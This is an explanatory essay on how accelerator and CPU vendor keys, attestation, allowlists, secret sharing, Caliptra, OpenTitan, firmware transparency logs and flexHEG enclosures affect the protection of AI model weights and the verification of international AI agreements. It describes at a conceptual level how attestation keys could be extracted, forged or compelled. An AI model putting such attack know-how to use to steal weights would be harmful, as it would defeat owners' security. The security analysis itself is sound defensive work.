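A government may be able to order a vendor to use its keys. In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone accepted only software signed by Apple. The order called for a version that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode and run only on that phone. Apple refused, arguing that the government had no authority to make it weaken its product. The Justice Department withdrew in March after another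 party helped it unlock the phone, so no higher court decided the question.

Apple also argued that the work was burdensome, estimating that it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Complying with an order to certify a false chip would take much less work, since the vendor would only have to sign one certificate and nothing on any customer's machine would change. The certifying key is therefore more exposed to legal pressure than the firmware-signing key, although nobody has reported such an order to a chip vendor.

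Such an order would matter most to a model owner in another country, because a government could demand weights directly from a developer within its own jurisdiction.

Insiders may have the same access without an order. The people who run a factory's provisioning system can presumably request certificates, and firmware engineers can submit code for signing. Positive Technologies claims that Intel also has a special debugging module for its management engine that leaves the fused secrets readable, and calls it a "backdoor" through which Intel's engineers could extract those secrets from any platform. Its researchers say they have never encountered the module, and infer its abilities from the boot ROM code that would run it. Intel's engineers need some way to diagnose faulty chips, so the module's existence wouldn't prove bad intent, but whoever could get such a module signed would have unusual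 power over the chips.

#### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an accelerator designed to meet US export rules for China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to include location tracking, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer then wrote that NVIDIA GPUs have no kill switches and should never have them, because criminals and hostile governments could exploit such features.

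China published no evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA's denial also doesn't address the question of keys, because the ability to sign firmware isn't a hidden feature, and NVIDIA openly requires its GPUs to accept only firmware it has signed. A customer can believe the denial and still worry about what NVIDIA might sign in future, or what a US court or agency might ask it to sign.

### Two states and one vendor

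The dispute would be harder to settle if governments used attestation to check each other. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit certain AI training runs, and each relied on reports from NVIDIA GPUs in the other's data centres. The US government could, in principle, compel NVIDIA to certify fake chips or sign firmware that misreports what an American data centre is doing, and China would still see valid signatures. The United States would worry instead that Chinese operators with physical control of the chips could extract their attestation keys, as researchers have already done with Intel and AMD processors.

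In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate security features built into chips as offering the most transparency into how chips are used, but they list untrusted suppliers among the approach's severe security problems. The research they propose includes open hardware designs that outsiders have thoroughly vetted, and methods for scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design.

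Those measures would deal with hidden circuits, but not with a signature the vendor is later pressured into making. So neither state seems likely to accept one company's root key as the only evidence. Baker and colleagues combine on-chip features with devices outside the chip that both sides have inspected, and with human sources such as whistleblowers. Some of those devices could be fitted to existing chips, so a state wouldn't have to trust the chip's own report.

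A model developer that licenses weights to a company in a rival country has a milder version of the same problem, because the licensee's government might distrust the chip vendor that the developer depends on.

### How vendors protect their keys

A vendor's most important keys are probably harder to steal than anything on a customer's server. Companies that issue certificates normally keep root keys in HSMs and require several employees to approve sensitive operations. They can also keep the root offline and use intermediate keys for daily work. Outside auditors can check these procedures. NVIDIA's switch-tray hierarchy follows this pattern, with separate root, headquarters and factory keys, but the public description doesn't specify how many people must approve a signature or who audits the process.

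As of late 2026, no leak of an accelerator vendor's attestation root or chip-certifying keys is publicly known. Gu and colleagues' survey of attacks on NVIDIA GPUs lists none. Companies have lost other kinds of secrets: RSA lost authentication-token seeds, MSI lost its own keys as a computer maker, and NVIDIA lost expired Windows certificates. A thief who wanted one model and already had the server could extract that machine's own key with cheap equipment, as in TEE.fail, without breaking into Intel.

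That record is encouraging but short, because NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation only with Hopper. A spy agency that had copied a certifying key would want to use it sparingly and keep the copy secret. The lack of a known leak is therefore better evidence against careless handling, which tends to become public, than against copying by a spy agency.

An HSM prevents an intruder from copying the key but may still sign whatever a compromised computer sends it. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post about certificate authorities in general, argues that secure facilities already make physical theft of a key unlikely and that compromise from outside is the likelier danger. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browser makers removed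 DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

Browsers could drop the certificate authority DigiNotar because its customers could get certificates elsewhere. Only NVIDIA can certify an H100 at manufacture, so verifiers that dropped its root certificate would reject every genuine H100 as well as any forgeries.

### Where the description is accurate

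The CPU vendor's chip-certifying key is a single point of failure when a key release service accepts any processor with a valid certificate chain. Whoever holds that key can forge attestation for a confidential VM that doesn't exist and receive the model's key. If the service also requires a GPU report, the attacker only has to obtain a genuine one. NVIDIA's certifying key is also a single point of failure in a one-boundary design, where the accelerator itself receives the model's key. On the H100, someone holding NVIDIA's key would also need control of a host running a genuine VM, which a dishonest cloud administrator or licensee already has.

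An owner can reduce its dependence on the vendor's keys by enrolling the public keys of its own chips and rejecting all others. According to the draft standard for device identities from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, a verifier that trusts the vendor's root relies on the vendor's security for as long as it does so, whereas a data-centre operator that certifies its own devices relies on the vendor only during enrolment. After that, someone with a stolen vendor certifying key can't add false chips to the owner's list of enrolled chips.

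Enrolment doesn't protect against a stolen record of device secrets, because the thief has the real keys of enrolled chips. Where a vendor keeps such records, they are a single point of failure even for a careful owner. Intel's older documentation describes such records, and AMD's design suggests that AMD keeps them too. NVIDIA's public statements suggest that it doesn't, but they don't confirm it.

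A firmware-signing key is a single point of failure for the chips that accept it if the signed code can access the identity secret or write its own measurements. Otherwise, a strict verifier would detect the unfamiliar firmware. The risk from a firmware-signing key is the hardest to remove, because fuses may prevent the vendor from changing the key.

The key that a verification service uses to sign its tokens is a single point of failure only if the key release service accepts a token without checking the underlying attestation reports. An owner who runs its own verifier avoids the problem. The keys that sign reference values and revocation information are not single points of failure. Someone who holds one can approve bad firmware or hide a revocation, but to obtain the weights they still need either firmware that the chip will load or a second stolen key.

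## What limits the damage when a chip or vendor key is compromised?

When a vendor learns that somebody has copied a chip's signing key, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and key release services will then refuse that chip's reports. Revocation can't recall a model's decryption key that a service has already released. The thief can use that key on any computer, without contacting anyone, to decrypt any copy of the weights that the owner encrypted with it, including copies made years ago. After decrypting the weights, the thief no longer needs the key.

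A model's owner therefore has to limit the damage in advance by deciding how much each key can decrypt and how many machines can obtain it.

### New keys, separate keys and release records

After a suspected leak, the owner can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but whether this helps depends on what the thief already has.

| What the thief has | What a new encryption key achieves |
|---|---|
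| The old key, but no copy of the encrypted weights | Protects the weights, provided that the owner deletes every file encrypted with the old key |
| A copy of the encrypted weights, but no key | Nothing by itself; the owner must also destroy the old key, including copies in machines that received it |
| Both | Nothing for this model |

The owner can also encrypt the weights with a different key for each site, so that a stolen key opens only that site's file. This helps when a thief gets a key from one site and an encrypted file from another, for example from a stolen backup. Separate keys do not help if the thief gets the key and the file from the same site, because every site's file contains the same weights. The Secret Network had no such separation, so one vulnerable machine exposed the master key for every transaction. Google describes separation as a principle of its own data centres,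 where an attacker who has compromised one chip must still steal further credentials to reach other systems or regions.

Encrypting each version of a model with a separate key protects later versions when an earlier key leaks. The protection is only partial if the developer made the new version by training the old one further, since a thief with the old weights could do some of that training too.

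A key release service should also record which chip received which key, when, and for which version. If a vendor later announces a flaw, the owner can look up which models went to affected chips. The records are of little use if the service's administrator can edit them, and they can't show what a machine does with a key after receiving it.

### Accepting only named chips

A key release service can accept any chip whose certificate leads back to the vendor's root, or only chips on a list, often called an allowlist. Suppose that each chip's signing key has a probability of 0.0001 of leaking while the model is worth stealing, and that leaks are independent. The probability that at least one of $n$ accepted chips leaks its key is

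$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

If each accepted chip's key independently has a 0.0001 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 63 per cent with 10,000 chips and about 1 per cent with 100. The 0.0001 is an assumption, because nobody has published a real leak rate.

The chips' risks are not independent if they all share a flaw. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody finds a way to extract the key from any chip of that model. The risk for the list of 100 roughly doubles, to 2 per cent, and shortening the list to ten chips only reduces it to 1.1 per cent. At that point, the owner gains more by using a second kind of chip or a better-guarded building than by shortening the list further.

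The calculation also assumes that leaks are accidental, but someone can buy an eligible server and extract its key on purpose, as the TEE.fail researchers did. If the service accepts any genuine chip, one extracted key is enough to obtain the model decryption key. A list of approved chips blocks outsiders using their own servers, but not a licensee whose own machines are on the list. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest listing only CPUs known to be in physically secure places.

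Blockchain networks have largely adopted such restrictions. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reviews how these networks responded to the 2025 attacks. Every network that published a response already had some control over who could join, or added one. The Secret Network now lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join automatically, while other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote.

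### Requiring several roots of trust

The service can also require evidence from several parties that hold separate keys. For an H100 server, the CPU vendor vouches for the confidential VM and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU. The site operator signs a statement that the machine is in its building, and the model's owner approves the individual chips and the software.

If two independent roots each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. The owner gets this benefit only if an attacker has to defeat both. When nothing binds the CPU report to the GPU report, an attacker who can forge the CPU report can pair it with a genuine GPU report from another computer. The chance of failure is then 1 per cent, however strong NVIDIA's keys are.

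Extra roots also protect only the decision to release the key. Once the key is released to an H100 server, a thief can take the weights from either the confidential VM or the GPU. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 2 per cent. The Ritual engineer argues more generally that one honest operator can expose a false result when several run the same computation, but every added operator that holds a secret can leak it.

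Roots may be less independent than they look, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies and one government could put pressure on the CPU and GPU vendors together. The engineer worries about secret orders to a cloud provider and a CPU vendor at once, but admits it is speculative that the vendor has kept the secrets of individual chips. The essay gives the national security letter as an example, but US law limits those letters to certain customer and transaction records, so a government would probably need a different kind of order.

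Site operators still provide incomplete evidence of where machines are running. According to the same essay, Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a confidential VM is running on its cloud, but a TDX quote from an ordinary Google confidential VM contains nothing signed by Google about the machine's location. Data Center Execution Assurance and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement are both meant to supply the missing evidence, but Intel's tools had not shipped when the essay appeared.

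Each added root also makes the model less available. Suppose the service needs a live answer from all four parties and each is reachable 99.9 per cent of the time. All four are reachable at the same time 99.6 per cent of the time, so machines can't obtain a key for about 35 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single party. Servers that already hold the key keep running, so these outages affect restarts and new machines.

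A deliberate refusal is harder to plan for than an outage. A vendor acting on a government's order, or a site operator in a contract dispute, could keep the model from starting indefinitely. The owner could set up an emergency procedure that skips one approval, but attackers would then target that procedure.

### Splitting the model's key

Requiring several roots doesn't stop a corrupt administrator of the key release service, who can release the key without any report. The owner can deal with that by dividing the key among several release authorities, using a technique called secret sharing. Suppose any two of three authorities should be able to recover the key $K$. The owner picks a random number $a$ and a large prime $p$, and computes

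$$f(x) = K + a x \bmod p$$

The authorities receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$, and the owner destroys $a$. Anyone with the first two shares can calculate $K = 2f(1) - f(2) \bmod p$, and similar formulas work for the other pairs. With the toy values $p = 97$, $K = 42$ and $a = 31$, the shares are 73, 7 and 38. Twice 73 minus 7 is 139, and subtracting 97 gives 42. One share reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible $K$ there is some $a$ that would have produced that share.

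The table below assumes that each authority has a 1 per cent chance of having a corrupt administrator and is offline 0.1 per cent of the time, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that corrupt administrators can release the key | Time per year when no machine can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 1 per cent | 8.8 hours |
| Both of two authorities | 0.01 per cent | 17.5 hours |
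| Any two of three authorities | 0.03 per cent | 1.6 minutes |

Two of three is therefore a better choice than it first appears, since it tolerates one corrupt authority or one that is offline.

Splitting the decryption key among three authorities does not protect against a forged attestation report that all of them accept. If all three run the same verifier and trust the same vendor roots, an attacker with a copied provisioning certification key can send each of them the same forged report. Each authority then encrypts its share to the attacker's public key, and the attacker combines the shares. To prevent this, the owner has to make the authorities rely on different evidence. One could check the chips' reports, another could check the site operator's statement, and an employee at the third could confirm with the site that the start-up was planned.

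The confidential VM also reassembles the key from its shares, so an attacker who controls a genuine VM gets the whole key. Multiparty computation avoids this because several machines compute jointly on a secret that none of them holds in full. The Ritual engineer warns that it is slower and requires a great deal of network traffic. Both problems would be severe for a large model, which already strains the connections between GPUs in a single rack.

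### Caliptra and OpenTitan

All these measures still depend on the root of trust inside each chip, which outsiders usually can't examine. Two projects publish their designs so that others can look for faults before a manufacturer makes the boot ROM a permanent part of the chip.

Caliptra is a small security block that chip designers can build into a CPU or GPU. It measures the code that the chip starts and signs reports about that code. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). The project publishes its hardware code, firmware, tests and test results, and outside firms review each release and check parts of it mathematically.

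A list of enrolled chips doesn't protect against someone who has stolen records of the chips' secrets. The Caliptra 2.0 specification, published by the Open Compute Project, lets a chip generate its own secret at the factory, although manufacturers may still load one from outside. After delivery, the chip's owner can have it burn new random values into spare fuses. The chip then derives a new identity key from the factory secret and the new values. Someone who copied the factory secret can't calculate the new key, which is the only one the owner accepts.

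The owner must register the new key where nobody can interfere, because otherwise a thief with the factory secret could register their own key. This is a problem for licensed models because the licensee owns the chip. The model's developer would have to attend the registration or register the chips before handing them over.

Caliptra also requires two signatures on its firmware, one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner, so a stolen vendor key alone isn't enough to get firmware accepted. But a licensee controls the second signature on its own servers. The chip's certificate identifies the owner's key, so a model developer could require a key held by someone else.

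Operators may soon be able to certify their own devices more easily. CHIPS Alliance (2026), the industry group that hosts Caliptra's code, lists an October 2026 conference talk on a specification that lets data-centre operators and their tenants give a device a certificate independent of the vendor's. A model developer could use a tenant's certificate on rented machines.

The specification does not cover factory security or attacks that open the chip's package. A chip stores its secret in fuses, encrypted with a key built into its circuitry. The specification calls the built-in key a class key, which suggests that every chip of one product shares it. Intel's Gemini Lake processors used a similar arrangement, and researchers extracted the shared key.

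CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware design of Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025, and version 2.2 is in preparation. Dark Reading (2024) reported that the first chips containing Caliptra would appear in 2026. The specification lists AMD's server chips and Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips as committed users, but not NVIDIA's GPUs, although NVIDIA helped found the project. It is unclear whether AMD will use Caliptra for the keys that sign confidential-VM reports, or only to identify the processor and its firmware.

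OpenTitan is further along, but it is a separate chip. Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks containing it were on sale and that Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). Nuvoton makes the chip, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains the design.

*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes attacks on the production chip using lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements. The evaluation assumed a strong attacker with the chip in hand, and the project has published the test tools so that others can repeat the work. The institute's summary doesn't list which attacks succeeded, so it is better evidence that the chip is open to testing than that it resists attack.

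On a GPU board, a chip like OpenTitan would do the job of the external security chip on some H100 boards. It could check the stored firmware, but it couldn't protect the device identity key in the GPU's fuses.

#### What a rival state would have to check

A state that distrusts the manufacturer can read the published design, but it still has to check that the factory built the chip to match. Baker and colleagues propose scanning chips for this, but how to do so remains an unsolved research problem. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest two ways to rely less on such scans. One is to run the security functions on programmable chips, whose uniform structure makes hidden changes easier to spot. The other is to buy processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the results.

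Inspectors could also dismantle a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of a large batch contained altered circuits, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only one chip in a batch of 10,000 were altered, the same sample would have a 3 per cent chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits a treaty on large training runs, where cheating requires thousands of altered chips, but it protects model weights poorly because a single altered chip can expose them.

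At a meeting described by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, an IBM engineer presented a way to detect tampering during fabrication without destroying the chip. The method uses the factory's production data, so a rival state would need some reason to trust that data. Governance is another obstacle, because the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a slide deck. All four are American, so China could read the design but not vote on it.

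### Public logs of signed firmware

Even with an open design, a court could later order the vendor to sign malicious firmware, or somebody could steal the vendor's key and sign it themselves. A verifier can reduce this risk by checking a transparency log, which is a public list of approved firmware. The log's operator can add entries, but nobody can quietly remove them. The verifier rejects firmware that isn't in the log, even if the vendor's signature is valid, so whoever holds the vendor's key has to publish the malicious firmware's fingerprint before using it in an attack.

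The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash summarises the whole list. A verifier can check that a list of a million entries includes a particular one with about 20 hashes. If the operator showed different lists to different customers, the final hashes would differ, and customers who compared them would notice. Publishing signed reference values, as NVIDIA does, doesn't give the same protection by itself, because a vendor could send one customer a file that nobody else sees.

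A public log of firmware signatures exposes a bad signature but doesn't prevent it. Releasing a model's key takes seconds and can't be undone, so an entry published a minute before the attack doesn't help. The verifier could require each entry to have been public for a week, but this would also delay urgent security fixes. A log also doesn't stop a forged attestation report, because the forger can copy the fingerprint of approved firmware.

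Existing logs and published measurements cover only some of the relevant code. At the October 2026 conference, speakers from Microsoft and the company KonaSense were due to present a log for the firmware in servers' management controllers, with a separate entry for each software package. According to the Ritual engineer, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs and signs the firmware's measurements, but doesn't publish the source code. Outsiders can therefore confirm that they have Google's file, but would have to reverse engineer it to find out what it does.

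Even a complete firmware log would miss code that nobody measures. A host gives each VM hardware descriptions called ACPI tables, which can contain code that the VM's operating system runs with access to the VM's private memory. Researchers have attacked confidential VMs this way. Google doesn't publish signed reference values for its tables, so an attacker who controls the host might put a backdoor in them without changing the logged firmware. To check for backdoors, a rival state would need the source code, a build process that turns it into exactly the logged file, and a measurement of everything else the machine runs.

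### The flexHEG enclosure

Open designs and logs don't stop someone from attaching a recording device to a server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG that is meant to protect against physical attacks. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor", which has a public design and monitors the data going in and out. Weights could leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, and only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them.

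If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs reports. One type of sensor is a mesh of fine wires in the wall. Cutting or moving a wire changes the mesh's electrical properties, and a battery keeps the sensor working when the server is unplugged. Petrie and Aarne also describe a mesh that produces the key from its own physical irregularities, so that damage to the mesh destroys the key. Rebuilding the key from the mesh might take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks, so a designer would probably use active sensors as well.

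A cheaper enclosure would only show that somebody had opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking past use of chips, where inspectors need to catch tampering on a large scale. It wouldn't be enough to protect weights, because the owner would learn of the theft only after the thief had the model. They also suggest that each accelerator regularly signal that all is well, so that the owner can investigate any that stop.

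To protect an H100 server against attacks like TEE.fail, the enclosure would have to include the CPU and its memory modules as well as the GPU.

Such an enclosure is hard to build. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving an opening for a probe. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but it contains more parts that could fail, and technicians can't open it for repairs. The designers could include spare accelerators to replace any that fail.

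The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that they can't estimate. That cost might not deter an attacker seeking weights worth billions.

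In 2026 flexHEG remains a proposal with early prototype work, and no accelerator on sale is known to include it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG would displace older ones in frontier AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts. An add-on for existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought one version could be ready to retrofit within two years, but they also list flexHEG among the technologies that still need years of research.

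The proposal also changes who can approve new firmware. An update could require signatures from several states instead of one vendor, so stealing or commandeering one key wouldn't be enough to approve it. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless it installed an update every three months, for example. A few states could then halt chips everywhere by withholding their signatures. Requiring several roots of trust creates the same availability problem on a smaller scale. The designers would also keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. China, which questioned NVIDIA about remote shutdown in the H20, would presumably want to verify that separation itself.

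Rival states would have to inspect the factories that make the enclosures and guarantee processors, and take some finished units apart. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras. A model's owner could likewise put a guard and a camera at the licensee's server room years before a flexHEG enclosure is available, though the footage, like a broken seal, might only show how the weights were lost.
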